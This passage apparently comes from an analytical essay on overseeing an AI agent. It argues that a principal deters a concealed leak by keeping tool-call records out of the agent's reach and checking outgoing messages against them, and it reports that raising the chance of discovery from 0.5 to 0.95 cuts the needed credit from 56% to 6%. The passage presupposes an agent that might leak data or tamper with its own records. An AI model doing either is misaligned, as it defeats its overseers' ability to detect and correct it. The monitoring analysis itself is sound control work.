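A principal can do more by raising the chance of discovery. It largely controls that chance because it can keep the agent's tool-call records where the agent can't change them. If someone compares every outgoing message with those records and this raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.95, the credit needed for a repairable leak falls from 56% to 6%. Even for the diagnosis, crediting half of the small repair would then be enough.
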